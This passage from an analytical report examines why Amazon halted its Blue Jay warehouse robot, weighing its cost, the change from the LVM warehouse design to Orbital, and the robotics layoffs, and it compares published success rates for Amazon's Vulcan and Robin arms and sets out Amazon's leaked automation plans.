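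Amazon may have designed Blue Jay so that the remaining arms could keep working after one failed. A technician might still need to stop them to reach the broken arm safely.

The reported reasons may all have been part of one decision about whether Blue Jay would pay for itself soon enough. Difficult manufacturing raises a robot's price, difficult installation adds to the total cost, and trouble in operation reduces the savings. Each problem could have been tolerable alone, but together they could have made Blue Jay take too long to pay for itself.

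### What happened to the staff

Amazon moved people who had worked on Blue Jay to other robotics projects. TechRadar reported that these projects used the robot's core technology. Jacobs wrote that "several" employees had moved, so the whole team may not have moved.

On March 3, 2026, Amazon confirmed that it had laid off staff in its robotics unit. Citing two unnamed people, Bensinger reported in the Reuters article *Amazon cuts more jobs; this time in robotics unit* that the company had cut at least 100 white-collar jobs. Amazon did not give a number. It told Vimal's publication that it was eliminating "a relatively small number of robotics roles" and would provide severance pay, health insurance benefits and help finding new jobs. Scott Dresser, the head of the robotics division, called the cuts "difficult but necessary" in a message to employees, according to Thubron. He also told them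 that robots remained a "strategic priority". Amazon did not close the division, although Bensinger and Thubron both wrote that the company had "axed" it.

None of these reports claims that the end of Blue Jay caused the layoffs. Bensinger wrote only that the layoffs came after the halt, and Vimal and Thubron mentioned both events without saying that one led to the other. Ekpotu made the clearest statement, calling the layoffs a separate action, but gave no evidence for it and, in the same article, wrongly presented the unnamed sources' reasons as Amazon's.

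Amazon's wider job cuts could explain the layoffs even if Blue Jay's cancellation played no part. The company cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026, together nearly 10% of its white-collar workforce. Another 100 layoffs would add about 0.3% to that total.

The job cuts and the halt may still be connected. The January cuts came in the same month as the halt, and a division under pressure to save money might drop an expensive project first and cut jobs later. Neither Amazon nor these reports gave the number of people laid off in March who had worked on Blue Jay.

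## Did a change of warehouse design make Blue Jay redundant?

Amazon may also have been replacing the type of warehouse it designed Blue Jay for. Business Insider's unnamed sources said the robot was part of a same-day warehouse design called the Local Vending Machine, or LVM, and that Amazon was replacing it with a new design called Orbital. If so, Amazon might have had little use for Blue Jay even at a reasonable price.

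### From LVM to Orbital

LVM was apparently designed like a warehouse-sized vending machine, with the products and the mechanism that fetches them housed together. Jacobs, summarizing Business Insider's report, describes LVM sites as "largely monolithic", with the automation built into a single massive structure. Blue Jay had to fit into that structure, which left engineers little room to rearrange its hardware.

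Orbital would consist of smaller units that Amazon could arrange in different layouts and install more quickly. According to TechRepublic, the first Orbital same-day site will probably not open until 2027. Amazon also plans a robot system called Flex Cell, which would stand on the floor and reuse parts of Blue Jay's technology. Neither article gives the size of an Orbital unit, its method of storing products or the number of arms on a Flex Cell.

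An undated Amazon job ad confirms that LVM was a real project. Amazon wanted a product manager to work under the leader of its Local Vending Machine team and plan highly automated warehouses for very fast delivery in cities, with operations that "scale down to small footprints".

That phrase is hard to reconcile with a massive structure, and so is an earlier description of LVM by Brittain Ladd, a supply chain consultant and former Amazon executive. *Inside Project Juniper, Amazon’s hotly anticipated secret micro-fulfilment and mobile retail strategy* (2024), an article on the retail technology site RTIH, quotes a LinkedIn post in which Ladd called LVM a micro-fulfillment center. Micro-fulfillment centers are small automated warehouses, often inside or behind a store. Ladd praised LVM's "exceptional flexibility" and wrote that Amazon could build one of 5,000 square feet or of 50,000 or more.

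Both descriptions could be right. LVM may have been easy to adapt to different buildings at the design stage but hard to rearrange once installed. The design may also have grown over time, or people who preferred Orbital may have made its predecessor sound clumsier than it was.

If Ladd's schedule was right, LVM can't have been widespread. He expected the first LVM test site in February 2025 and general availability in the second half of that year, but Amazon already had 46 same-day sites in 2023. TechRepublic calls LVM an "older" model, but that may mean only that it came before Orbital. Existing same-day sites also use movable pods and separate stations, which do not look like LVM's single fixed structure. Blue Jay would therefore probably have been used mainly at LVM sites that Amazon still intended to build, and dropping the design would have immediately eliminated most of the places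 where it could be used. Jacobs and TechRepublic do not say whether the test warehouse in South Carolina was an LVM site.

### Ceiling or floor

The reports do not explain why Flex Cell would stand on the floor, but there are good engineering reasons for it.

In a fixed structure, engineers decide once where the containers, conveyors and arms go. The steel frame that holds the storage can also carry the track, so the arms may not need a separate support. The arms reach down into the containers from above, which leaves the floor below free for conveyors. Because the layout stays the same for years, the cost of hanging and calibrating the machine is spread over that time.

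A modular site loses most of these advantages. If Amazon adds a row of storage or moves a conveyor, arms on a fixed ceiling track may no longer reach the containers. Someone then has to take the track down, hang it elsewhere and recalibrate every arm.

Factories avoid this problem with robot cells. A cell is a robot together with the equipment around it, often on a shared base. When a forklift moves the base, the distances between the arms, the cameras and the containers stay almost the same. Technicians can therefore assemble and test the cell in a factory, and the warehouse mainly has to provide a level floor, power and a data connection. Flex Cell's name suggests a machine of this kind, though Amazon may use "cell" more loosely.

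Modular equipment also lets a company add capacity as orders grow. For example, if a fixed warehouse can handle 50,000 orders a day but receives only 20,000 a day in its first year, 60% of the capacity the company has paid for goes unused that year. With modular units that each handle 10,000 orders a day, the company could start with two and buy the rest later.

A floor-mounted machine takes up floor space, which Blue Jay was supposed to save, and this matters most at small sites. But the back rooms of stores differ in height and roof construction. A company that wants hundreds of small sites would have to work out how to hang the machine at each one, and giving up some floor space may be cheaper.

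### Ladd's account of the cancellation

Ladd reported the end of LVM before Business Insider did. RTIH's *Amazon pins grocery ambitions on Orbital platform* covered his post in January 2026, in the week Amazon confirmed 16,000 job cuts. Ladd wrote that several employees who were losing their jobs had contacted him to say that Amazon had canceled LVM and would replace it with Orbital. Orbital would also replace other automated storage in Amazon's buildings. Inside stores, it would handle chilled, frozen and room-temperature products.

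According to Ladd, Amazon had spent $612 million over five years trying to build an automated system that could pick groceries and other retail products faster than any competitor's. One of his contacts told him, "We are burning a lot of capital and we aren't delivering."

Ladd did not name these contacts, and Amazon did not respond to RTIH's request for comment. The $612 million may have gone to LVM, Orbital or both. Five years of spending would have begun in about 2021, so at least some of the money probably went to LVM. In that case, the warehouse design Blue Jay depended on may have had its own cost problems. If the contact was complaining about Orbital, however, Blue Jay's successor was joining a project already in trouble. The sum was small for Amazon, at about $122 million a year, or 0.06% of the $200 billion it could spend on capital projects in 2026.

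Ladd's record is mixed. In 2024 he wrote that Amazon was installing a system from the robotics company Fulfil in a Whole Foods store, and Amazon later opened one. He also predicted that LVM would meet all of Amazon's needs for micro-fulfillment centers by 2026 and that Amazon would license it to other companies for a fraction of what competitors charged. Fifteen months later he reported that LVM had been cancelled. He seems to know more about what Amazon is building than about how well it will work, and the January post is mostly about what Amazon is building.

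Ladd's post came before Business Insider's report, so the report can't have been its source. There are therefore two accounts of the change from LVM to Orbital, although the same insiders may have talked to both Ladd and Business Insider. Ladd does not mention Blue Jay in the passages that RTIH quotes, so the claim that Amazon designed the robot for LVM still depends on Business Insider's sources.

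*Amazon Robotics shuts down Blue Jay sortation project* (Hernández Dalas, 2026), reposted from The Robot Report, can give the impression that Amazon confirmed the change. A sentence about Orbital starts with "Amazon said" but ends with "according to some sources". The article then quotes Ladd's post and includes no statement from Amazon about Orbital.

### Why groceries favor small sites

Business Insider's sources linked Orbital to groceries. Jacobs writes that the modular design could let Amazon put micro-fulfillment centers behind stores, especially for chilled and perishable goods, where the company trails Walmart. BGR's *Amazon Quietly Abandoned Its Robot Innovation* adds that Amazon expects Orbital to help its Whole Foods supermarkets with perishable and frozen products.

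A supermarket is a good place for such a warehouse because it already has refrigeration, regular deliveries of fresh food and customers nearby. Walmart has this advantage at a much larger scale. *Amazon’s Project Kobe combines Walmart-style supercenters with robot warehouses* (Drecksler, 2026) cites the market research company Numerator, which puts Amazon’s share of the US grocery market at 3% and Walmart’s at 21%.

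Amazon, however, calls itself the second-largest grocer in the country, with more than $150 billion in gross grocery sales in 2025. If that were 3% of the market, Americans would spend $5 trillion a year on groceries, so the two figures must count different things. Amazon's total probably includes many household products that Numerator leaves out.

Faster delivery makes stock near customers more valuable. Silverstein (2026), in *Will high-speed grocery delivery allow Amazon and Walmart to close the gap*, reported in June that Amazon and Walmart were building 30-minute delivery services. If the drive to a customer takes 25 minutes, only five remain to prepare the order. A few large warehouses at the edge of a city can't serve most of its residents that quickly.

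Amazon was also closing its Amazon Fresh supermarkets and Amazon Go convenience stores and would probably convert some Fresh locations to Whole Foods, according to EMARKETER's *Amazon pulls the plug on Fresh, Go stores*. This made Whole Foods more important as a place for small warehouses.

Grocery orders would have been difficult for Blue Jay because they contain many items. If Amazon's 75% figure applied to groceries, and items were independent as in the earlier example, the robot could have completed only 0.3% of orders with 20 items. Even a machine that handled 99% of items would complete 82% of such orders. A grocery machine needs to handle almost every item, or people must finish most of the orders.

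### What Amazon buys in the meantime

While it develops Orbital, Amazon is using other companies' systems. It built a 10,000-square-foot micro-fulfillment center in the back of the Whole Foods store in Plymouth Meeting, Pennsylvania. The center holds more than 12,000 products, including fresh food from Whole Foods and national brands that aren't on the store's shelves. Fulfil, a Silicon Valley company, supplied the automation, which it designed specifically for groceries. Its robots, called ShopBots, retrieve and sort products from every temperature zone.

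A shopper in the store can scan a QR code, order laundry detergent in Amazon's app and pick it up at a counter, often within ten minutes. Online customers can combine Whole Foods and Amazon products in one order. The robots prepare each order within minutes, but an employee still finalizes it. Neil Saunders, a retail analyst quoted in Axios' *Amazon tests robot-powered Whole Foods hybrid*, said Amazon wanted customers to spend more "without diluting the Whole Foods brand". The hidden warehouse helps by keeping the mass-market products out of the aisles.

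Amazon has chosen AutoStore, a Norwegian company, to supply the robots for its planned supercenters. These robots drive on top of a dense grid of stacked bins and lift out the ones they need. Drecksler reports that each store would cover 225,000 square feet and carry about 250,000 products, nearly twice as many as a typical Walmart supercenter. The first would open in Orland Park, Illinois, in late 2027. Amazon has also confirmed locations in Oak Brook, Illinois, and in Cherry Hill and Edison, New Jersey. According to internal documents, dozens more could follow if the first ones succeed.

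Ladd's contacts said Amazon would prefer to install Orbital in the first supercenter, but he doubted it would be ready. He expected AutoStore's system there to cover 50,000 square feet, or 22% of the store. EMARKETER mentions only a "limited warehouse component".

| Type of site | Automation | Floor area | Products | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole Foods in Plymouth Meeting | Fulfil | 10,000 square feet for the warehouse | More than 12,000 | Open |
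| Planned supercenter | AutoStore | 225,000 square feet for the whole store | About 250,000 | First opening planned for late 2027 |
| Existing same-day site | Mainly Amazon's own | About 220,000 square feet on average | 100,000 to 150,000 | 79 sites in February 2026 |
| Orbital same-day site | Amazon's own | Unknown | Unknown | First opening reported for 2027 |

According to Drecksler, Amazon expects fulfillment in the warehouses inside its supercenters to cost about 12% more than in its fastest same-day warehouses. The company seems willing to pay extra to offer more products close to customers, so a high cost alone would not necessarily have ruled out Blue Jay. Amazon will also be able to compare Orbital with the Fulfil and AutoStore systems, and if those work well, it may have less reason to finish Orbital.

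There seems to have been no substantial news about Orbital or Flex Cell since March 2026, and no confirmation or change of the 2027 date. In August, *Amazon eyes ‘fully automated’ delivery stations* (Bishop, 2026) described a different internal plan, Project Tetromino. The plan might use technology from the startup Boxbot, whose storage trays put packages in the right order for loading into vehicles. Project Tetromino is for delivery stations, which handle sealed packages, so it does not show what happened to a robot for loose products.

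### Was it the price or the building?

It would have made sense for Amazon to remove the ceiling track and keep the software for recognizing and gripping products whether Blue Jay was too expensive or no longer had a suitable building. Flex Cell's floor mount is therefore weak evidence for either explanation, since it would make the robot cheaper to install and easier to use in a modular site.

Changes to the rest of the machine would be better evidence. If the price was the main problem, Amazon is likely to simplify the hardware, perhaps with fewer arms and more standard parts, and use the result wherever it pays for itself, including in existing same-day sites. If Blue Jay was a good machine for a canceled building, Amazon is likely to keep most of the hardware and mainly change the frame and the connections to the storage around it. Clark's vague statement that "nearly all of the technologies"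 would live on fits the second explanation slightly better.

The timing of the halt is weak evidence that cost or operating problems ended Blue Jay. Amazon stopped the robot at least 11 months before the first Orbital site could open. A change in future warehouses did not force Amazon to switch off a robot that was already installed, and if Blue Jay had saved more than it cost to run, Amazon could have kept using it. But a prototype is mainly meant to help engineers build later versions, and with none expected, Amazon may have needed the engineers elsewhere.

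The change of warehouse design explains Amazon's quick reversal better than the robot's cost does. In October 2025, Amazon still expected Blue Jay to become a core technology at same-day sites. Its engineers must have known roughly what the prototype cost by then, although they may not yet have known what it would cost to produce in quantity. A decision to cancel LVM could have suddenly changed the robot's prospects. But neither Ladd nor Jacobs says when Amazon made that decision, so it may have come before the unveiling.

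The two problems probably made each other worse. Without LVM, Amazon would have needed fewer Blue Jay machines, and a smaller order makes each one more expensive. Amazon also had less time to recover the cost of each machine. In the earlier invented example, where a $3 million machine saves $450,000 a year, rebuilding the site after five years would leave $750,000 of the cost unrecovered.

Cost may have led Amazon to cancel both LVM and Blue Jay, the robot it had designed for LVM. Fox News attributes Blue Jay's limits to complex engineering and high installation costs inside a "tightly integrated warehouse system". If such a system made every new machine expensive to install, Amazon could have dropped both for the same reason.

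Flex Cell's first installation could help show whether Blue Jay's price or the change of building was the larger problem. If Amazon puts a simpler version with one or two arms into its existing same-day sites, the price probably mattered more. If Flex Cell keeps most of Blue Jay's arms and appears only in Orbital sites, the change of building probably mattered more.

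## How well do Amazon's other robots handle the same work?

A company could cancel even a robot that handles products well if it costs too much or if the warehouse design it was meant for is dropped. Commentators such as Tangermann took Blue Jay's cancellation as a sign that AI struggles with physical work. Amazon published no Blue Jay results that would test this claim, but its researchers have published detailed results for two other robots, Vulcan and Robin.

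Vulcan is a closer comparison to Blue Jay than Robin is, because Vulcan stows and picks loose products while Robin moves sealed packages. Amazon's announcement, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025), listed Vulcan among the breakthroughs that Blue Jay built on.

### How Vulcan works in a crowded pod

Vulcan is two robots, one for stowing and one for picking. Hudson and colleagues built the stowing robot for fabric pods. Amazon says the compartments in these pods are about a foot square and hold up to ten items each on average, so a robot can hardly reach in without touching something.

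Most industrial robots avoid contact. Hogg (2025), in *Amazon is rolling out a robot with a sense of touch*, explains that when earlier robots met a soft barrier, they either made an emergency stop or smashed through it. Vulcan's tools have sensors that measure force and twisting in every direction, so the robot can push against things and ease off in time. In Amazon Science's *How Amazon’s Vulcan robots use touch to plan and execute motions*, project lead Aaron Parness compares this to how people pick up a coin from a table, touching the table first and then sliding their fingers along it until they feel the coin.

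To begin stowing, a person checks each product and puts it on a conveyor. A rack with 32 slots holds the products, which gives the robot a choice of shapes and sizes for each pod. When a pod arrives, pairs of cameras photograph it through the elastic bands. Neural networks outline the compartments, bands and items, and estimate how far back each item sits as if the bands were not there. The engineers trained the networks partly on artificial pictures of pods, to which a generative AI model had added the bands.

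The software then estimates how much room each compartment has, including the room the robot could make by pushing items together. It compares the waiting products with up to 52 compartments and looks for a match that will work and won't take long. Meanwhile, a foam disk turns the chosen product so it will fit tightly, and a second arm hooks the bands and pulls them out of the way.

If there isn't enough room in the compartment, the main arm slides in a thin aluminum blade and sweeps the items to one side. The force sensors limit how hard it pushes, and where the blade stops shows how wide the gap is. If the gap is too narrow, the robot sends the product back to the rack.

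The gripper holds the product between two paddles with small conveyor belts on them and stays outside the compartment while the belts feed the product in. As the product leaves, the paddles should close. If they stay apart, the software classifies the product as stuck, and the belts pull it back.

The picking robot has a harder search because it needs one particular product and can't choose whichever is easiest. Software first checks existing photographs of the compartment and passes the job to a person if too many things block the target. At the pod, a camera on the arm projects an infrared pattern to measure depth. A neural network sorts the objects in view into unobstructed items, items under others, items behind others, and things that aren't products, such as bands. Another model identifies the target without a barcode scan by comparing it with earlier pictures of the same product.

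The robot then looks for a flat patch with a clear way out and attaches a suction cup. As it pulls, it monitors the vacuum and takes ten pictures a second to check whether the other items have moved. If the first grip fails, it tries another. After too many failures, a person takes over.

### Stowing 100,000 times

Vulcan's stowing robot had made more than 500,000 stows in a working warehouse when Hudson and colleagues described it in 2025. They analyzed the latest 100,000 attempts, and human observers checked every outcome.

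| Outcome | All attempts | Into existing free space | After sweeping items aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 85.9% | 90.7% | 66.7% |
| Robot kept hold of the product for another try | 9.3% | 5.7% | 23.7% |
| Drop, damage or other defect | 4.8% | 3.6% | 9.7% |

About one attempt in five required sweeping, and these attempts failed much more often. The robot can misjudge how far the items will move, particularly when one is heavy or partly hidden. Long, rigid items also get in the way of the blade, and soft ones can wrap around it, so the robot can't detect whether it has reached the wall.

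Of the 4,830 defects, 3,767 were drops, in which the product or something already in the pod fell to the floor. Another 244 were cases of damage, and the remaining 819 included products that hung out of the compartment and bands that did not close properly.

The elastic bands were the leading cause of drops. The second arm failed to clear them completely on 4.8% of stows, which caused 19% of the drops. Sometimes a band flung the product back out. The robot went ahead even when it detected a band in the way, because 60% of those stows still succeeded. Soft products also caused trouble. One bagged toy caught on the edge of the compartment, folded downward and slid out, and it was so soft that the force sensors gave little warning.

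More than a quarter of the damage came from products hitting the floor. Another 14% involved books, whose pages can fold back against a neighboring item, and 10% came from the gripper crushing light boxes because it squeezed every item equally hard. A lighter grip would probably prevent the crushing. Predicting how a book's pages will bend is harder, and is closer to what commentators mean when they say that AI struggles with the physical world.

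In March 2025 the robot stowed 224 items an hour, nearly as many as the 243 that people stowed on the same floor. Its rate was well short of its design target of 300. In a separate test at one station, it exceeded the target, stowing 308 items an hour with the usual rules for choosing a product and a compartment. A model trained on the robot's own record of successes and failures raised this to 326.

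An average also doesn't show where the robot is most useful. People stow small items quickly but slow down when they have to crouch or climb a ladder. Hudson and colleagues estimated that if robots filled only the top rows, people would work 4.5% faster on the rest and wouldn't need the ladders.

### One pick in four goes back to people

*Vulcan Pick*, by Park, Kulick and colleagues, describes the picking robot, which began working in a warehouse in October 2024. Huxiu (虎嗅网) reports their results for January to March 2025. The warehouse software screened requests for suitability before sending 6,561 of them to the robot. The robot tried to pull out the product in 5,157 cases and succeeded in 4,690.

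The robot succeeded in 90.9% of its attempts, but 71.5% of all requests. The rates differ mostly because it left about 19.4% of requests to a person when it could not clear the bands or find a safe way to take the product. For example, it might have failed to recognize the product or found no good place for the suction cup.

When the robot abandons a pick, it avoids dropping the item, but a mobile robot must then carry the whole pod to another station, where a person picks the item. Park and colleagues warned that these extra trips could add to congestion, and they wanted better screening so that fewer unsuitable requests reach the robot. In a same-day warehouse, a second trip would also use up some of the time before the package's cutoff.

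These results are nearly two years old and come from an early deployment, so the robot may be much better now. But it would have to improve a great deal before a warehouse could run without people at the picking stations.

### The cost of rare failures

At 10,000 items a day, a 99% success rate still leaves 100 items for people to sort out. A 95% rate leaves 500, and a 99.9% rate leaves ten.

How much labor the robot saves depends partly on how long people spend dealing with its failures. A person stowing 243 items an hour would need about 41 hours to stow 10,000. Suppose a person needs three minutes per failure, an invented figure, to find the item, check it for damage and correct the record. At a 99% success rate, handling the failures would take five hours, or 12% of the labor the robot was supposed to save. At 95%, it would take 25 hours, or 61%.

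Vulcan's stowing robot avoids some of this disruption by keeping hold of a product when a stow fails. These unproductive attempts waste less than 20 seconds each on average and need no human help. Dropped products do need human help, so Hudson and colleagues were willing to accept some unproductive attempts but wanted far fewer defects before using many more robots.

On their figures, drops could erase most of the robots' advantage. One person can feed three robots, which together stow about 672 items an hour, or 2.8 times what a person stows by hand. At the measured rate, however, the robots would also drop about 29 items an hour, one every two minutes. If each drop took three minutes of a person's time, handling the drops would require almost one and a half extra workers. Output per worker would then be about 272 items an hour, only 12% more than by hand. If the robots dropped a quarter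 as many items, output per worker would be about 490 an hour.

Workers may need less than three minutes per drop, especially if they collect several items at once. People also drop and damage products, but Hudson and colleagues did not measure how often. The calculation also leaves out maintenance and the price of the machines. But it shows why a robot can match human speed and still save little labor.

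Even rare damage is expensive at Amazon's scale. If robots did all 14 billion of Amazon's yearly stows and damaged items as often as in the 100,000 attempts, they would damage about 34 million items a year. Hudson and colleagues wrote that damage has to stay very low for the system to be commercially viable.

### Robin and Sparrow have easier jobs

Robin is the best evidence that Amazon can make robotic arms work at scale. It takes sealed packages from a pile, and although these range from stiff boxes to crumpled plastic bags, the arm can reach them from above without getting past bands or walls.

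The difficult part is deciding which package to take first and where to grip it. Amazon's engineers first wrote rules, such as taking the largest package or the highest one. Both can fail, because a large package may lie under smaller ones, and a package may be highest only because one corner sticks up. The engineers replaced the rules with a model that learned from past picks. It estimates each grip's chance of success from features such as the package's height, the flatness of its surface and the number of suction cups that would touch it.

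*Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) reports that Robin arms using such a model picked more than 200 million packages with a 98% success rate. The other 2% is about four million failed picks. The arm may find no safe grip, drop the package, or pick up two at once.

In a direct comparison with about 1.16 million picks per method, the model succeeded in 93.73% of cases and the best set of rules in 92.28%. Li and colleagues did not explain why these rates were lower than the 98% for the whole fleet, so the difference between the methods is more informative than either rate. *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) reports that Robin handles up to six million packages a day. At six million packages, a gain of 1.45 percentage points would prevent 87,000 failures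 a day.

Better software could not prevent all failed picks. Li and colleagues examined picks that the model had wrongly predicted would succeed and found that many had failed because of worn or faulty suction cups. The model had no data on the cups' condition.

Sparrow's task is between Robin's and Vulcan's in difficulty. It handles loose products, but takes them from open containers. In Amazon's Sequoia storage system, workers first remove the ordered items, and Sparrow then combines the leftover stock so that full containers return to storage. If Blue Jay's arms also reached into open containers, Sparrow would be the best robot to compare it with, but Sparrow's success rate is unknown. Amazon said only that Sparrow was picking and sorting hundreds of thousands of customer orders in its early days at the San Marcos warehouse.

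### Is there enough data to train robots?

One common explanation for the slow progress of robots is a lack of training data. Language models learned from enormous amounts of text that people had already written, but no comparable collection exists of hands and grippers moving objects, with the forces involved and the results. Video shows a movement, but not how hard a person squeezed. A company that wants such data usually has to run robots, which is slow and expensive, or use simulation, which has its own errors.

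Amazon's robots produce data while they work, an advantage few companies can match. A Robin arm records what it saw, which grip it used and whether the package arrived. The first large model needed only about 395,000 such examples, and at five million packages a day, Robin could handle that many in about two hours. Training on newer records raised the chance that the model would rank a random successful pick above a random failed one from 72.5% to 75.5%, where guessing would give 50%.

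Vulcan's force sensors provide another kind of data, a measurement of how much room there really is each time the blade sweeps items aside. Hudson and colleagues used these measurements to train a model that estimated the room from pictures and product descriptions. Its typical error was 2.5 centimeters, compared with 4.0 for the robot's existing method, but they tested it only on recorded data.

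Newer research has made more use of such records. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* showed that data from robots running on hand-written rules can be used to train a better system. In 2023, a network that judged Robin's grips from color pictures alone did much worse than the simpler model. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (2025) reported that a larger network with several kinds of image data and suitable training could beat the simpler model. That paper tested its own method for improving Robin's picks on more than two million packages at test stations.

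But a large fleet does not necessarily produce the right data. Handling millions of sealed packages teaches a robot little about pushing a T-shirt aside in a crowded compartment. Amazon trained DeepFleet on millions of hours of warehouse data, according to Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination*, but that model predicts mobile robot traffic and does not control an arm.

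Robots that follow rules also tend to repeat the same choices. Under its rules, Vulcan put the largest product that would fit into the smallest suitable space, so Hudson and colleagues had many examples of tight fits and few of anything else. They let the robot choose a less promising option up to 5% of the time, which gave them more varied data but also caused more failures. They also had to keep collecting new data as they changed the robot's behavior.

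The shortage is therefore much less serious for Amazon than for most companies, but it still affects Amazon's new machines. Blue Jay had several arms in one space, and no existing robot had produced records of that arrangement. This may be one reason Amazon relied so heavily on simulation.

### Toward one model for many tasks

The Vulcan and Robin systems in these papers use learned models to recognize objects and predict whether an action will succeed, while engineers specify most of the movements. This differs from the more ambitious goal in robotics of a single model that turns camera images into arm movements for many different tasks, much as one language model can answer many kinds of questions.

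Amazon is moving toward more general models. According to 虎嗅网, Scott Dresser said in October 2026 that Sparrow used foundation models to handle the variety of products. The aim is to avoid writing separate rules for each kind of product. Amazon also says such models can improve its existing robots, but gives no success rates.

*Visual Foresight for Robotic Stow* (2026) presents a model that predicts what a compartment will look like after a stow, using images from Amazon's working warehouses. With an accurate prediction, a robot could reject a bad stow before trying it, which might prevent drops like the one with the bagged toy. A separate system still has to carry out the movement.

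Outside Amazon, the *SimWeaver* robots did well with cloth and bags. But they were tested briefly on single tasks, so their results are hard to compare with Vulcan's 100,000 attempts, during which people were constantly adding new products and the pods were often nearly full.

### How many of these robots are at work?

Some of Amazon's robots operate in many buildings, while others have stayed in one or a few, according to BTW Media. Robin, the most established of the robotic arms discussed here, sorted one billion packages in 2022.

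Amazon started with six Vulcan stowing robots in Spokane, Washington, and planned to add 30 more there. By May 2025 it also had Vulcan robots in Hamburg, Germany. Hogg reported that Amazon would install more in both countries in 2026, before a worldwide rollout. The Boston Globe's *Amazon’s newest robot, made in Massachusetts, gains a sense of touch* quoted a plan for thousands of them. In October 2026, Dresser expected Vulcan's use to expand in 2027, but 虎嗅网 gives no current number.

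| Robot | Work | Published success rate | Known deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | Moves sealed packages | 98% of more than 200 million picks (2023) | Up to 6 million packages a day in 2023 |
| Sparrow | Moves loose products between open containers | Unknown | In use in Texas by 2023; current number unknown |
| Vulcan, stowing | Puts products into fabric pods | 85.9% of 100,000 attempts (2025) | Six robots in Spokane in the pilot, with 30 more planned |
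| Vulcan, picking | Takes products out of fabric pods | 90.9% of attempts, 71.5% of requests (2025) | Hamburg in 2025; wider use of Vulcan expected in 2027 |
| Blue Jay | Stows, picks and consolidates | Unknown | One test site; stopped in January 2026 |

Amazon has only thousands of robotic arms but expects to more than double that number in 2026, so it presumably thinks that robots can handle objects.

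Amazon has said it normally tests a new robot on one small part of a warehouse's work, then on another part of the same site, and only then at other sites. Blue Jay's single test site was therefore not unusual for a new robot, but unlike Vulcan, Blue Jay never reached a second one.

### What Vulcan's results mean for Blue Jay

Vulcan stowed products in crowded pods almost as fast as people did, and Robin handled millions of packages a day, so the published results do not support the broad claim that AI fails at physical work. They better support a narrower claim, at least for early 2025, that robots handling loose products failed often enough to need people nearby. Some of those failures came from objects that bent or moved in ways the software had not predicted.

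Amazon kept Vulcan despite those failures, partly because it gave the robot a limited job. Vulcan works mainly on the highest and lowest compartments, which are hardest for people to reach, and people still handle many of the difficult products. Blue Jay was supposed to take over three kinds of work at once. Hudson and colleagues used several specialized machines for stowing alone, because each could be more reliable and they could work in parallel. Blue Jay also had several arms, but Amazon did not say how specialized they were.

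Combining three tasks also gives errors more chances to occur. Suppose a product has to be stowed, picked and consolidated, and each step independently succeeds 99% of the time. About 97% of products would get through all three steps without a failure, leaving roughly 300 out of 10,000 for people to handle. If each step succeeded 90.9% of the time, as Vulcan's picking attempts did, only 75% would get through. Retrying would fix some of these failures. Separate stations would have the same problem if they made the same errors.

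Amazon's figures for the types of products each robot can handle do not help to compare them. Amazon says that Vulcan can handle about three quarters of its products, almost the same share it gave for Blue Jay. Yet Vulcan's picking robot completed only 71.5% of requests that software had already screened for it. A robot may be able to handle a type of product but still fail when that product is at the back of a full compartment.

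Judging Blue Jay's handling would require knowing how often it dropped or damaged items and how many it moved per hour of human work, including time spent feeding the machine and clearing up after it. Blue Jay may have handled items better than Vulcan, particularly if it worked with open containers, but still cost too much to install. Or it may have dropped items so often that Amazon would have cancelled it even if installation had been cheap. Vulcan's record makes the first possibility believable but doesn't rule out the second.

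## Did the cancellation slow Amazon's automation or protect warehouse jobs?

Blue Jay was one machine in a larger automation plan, and Amazon kept automating after it cancelled the robot. The cancellation may have preserved several thousand jobs at same-day sites for a few years, far fewer than the hundreds of thousands of hires Amazon hoped to avoid.

The New York Times revealed that hope on October 21, 2025, the day before Amazon unveiled Blue Jay, in an article describing the company's internal strategy documents. The blogger apicciano reprinted most of the article in *Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs with Robots*.

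### The plan in the leaked documents

Amazon's automation team expected the company to avoid more than 160,000 US hires by 2027. In 2024, executives had told the board that they hoped to keep the US workforce from growing, even though they expected to sell twice as many products by 2033. That would avoid more than 600,000 hires. The two figures probably overlap, so adding them would count some jobs twice.

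Amazon had almost 1.2 million US employees at the time. If it would need 600,000 more without the new robots, its planners assumed that 50% more people could sell twice as many products, so they were already counting on some gains in efficiency.

The planners expected to save about 30 cents on each item that Amazon picks, packs and delivers, and $12.6 billion in total from 2025 to 2027. Dividing the total by 30 cents gives 42 billion items, or 14 billion a year. Amazon's workers stow slightly more than that by hand each year, so the planners seem to have spread the savings over most of the business, not just a few highly automated buildings. But the match may be partly luck, because if the savings grew steadily from nothing to 30 cents over the three years, the average would be 15 cents and the same total would imply 84 billion items.

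AL24 News' *Amazon Plans Major Automation Push to Replace Over 500,000 U.S. Jobs* attributed the $12.6 billion in savings to the avoided hires, which is plausible. If the number of avoided hires rose steadily to 160,000 over the three years, Amazon would avoid paying for about 240,000 years of work, saving $52,500 for each. A full-time worker who earns $19.50 an hour, the starting wage at Amazon's warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, makes about $40,600 a year before benefits and payroll taxes. Amazon would have to spend a little less than $10 billion on the automation, which would offset part of these savings.

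The robotics team's "ultimate goal" was to automate 75% of Amazon's operations, though the article gives no date for reaching it. Blue Jay's 75% is a separate figure, the share of item types the robot could handle. Carrying shelves and sorting sealed boxes also count as operations, so Amazon could achieve much of the team's goal without any robot that picks up loose products.

Shreveport was the template for much of the plan. It opened in 2024 with a thousand robots, and Amazon calculated that it needed a quarter fewer workers there than it would have without automation. Amazon expected the reduction to reach about half in 2026 and wanted to copy the design in about 40 buildings by the end of 2027. Shreveport has 2,000 employees. If that number already reflects the 25% reduction, the building would need about 2,670 without automation, and halving that would avoid some 1,330 jobs. Across 40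 such buildings, the total would be about 53,000 jobs, a third of the 160,000. This is a rough estimate because the buildings differ in size, but it explains how Amazon could expect large savings from warehouses that Blue Jay was not meant for.

The plan also covered buildings for very fast delivery, where Amazon was trying to employ few people. Amazon intended to use Blue Jay in these buildings.

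### Jobs that never open

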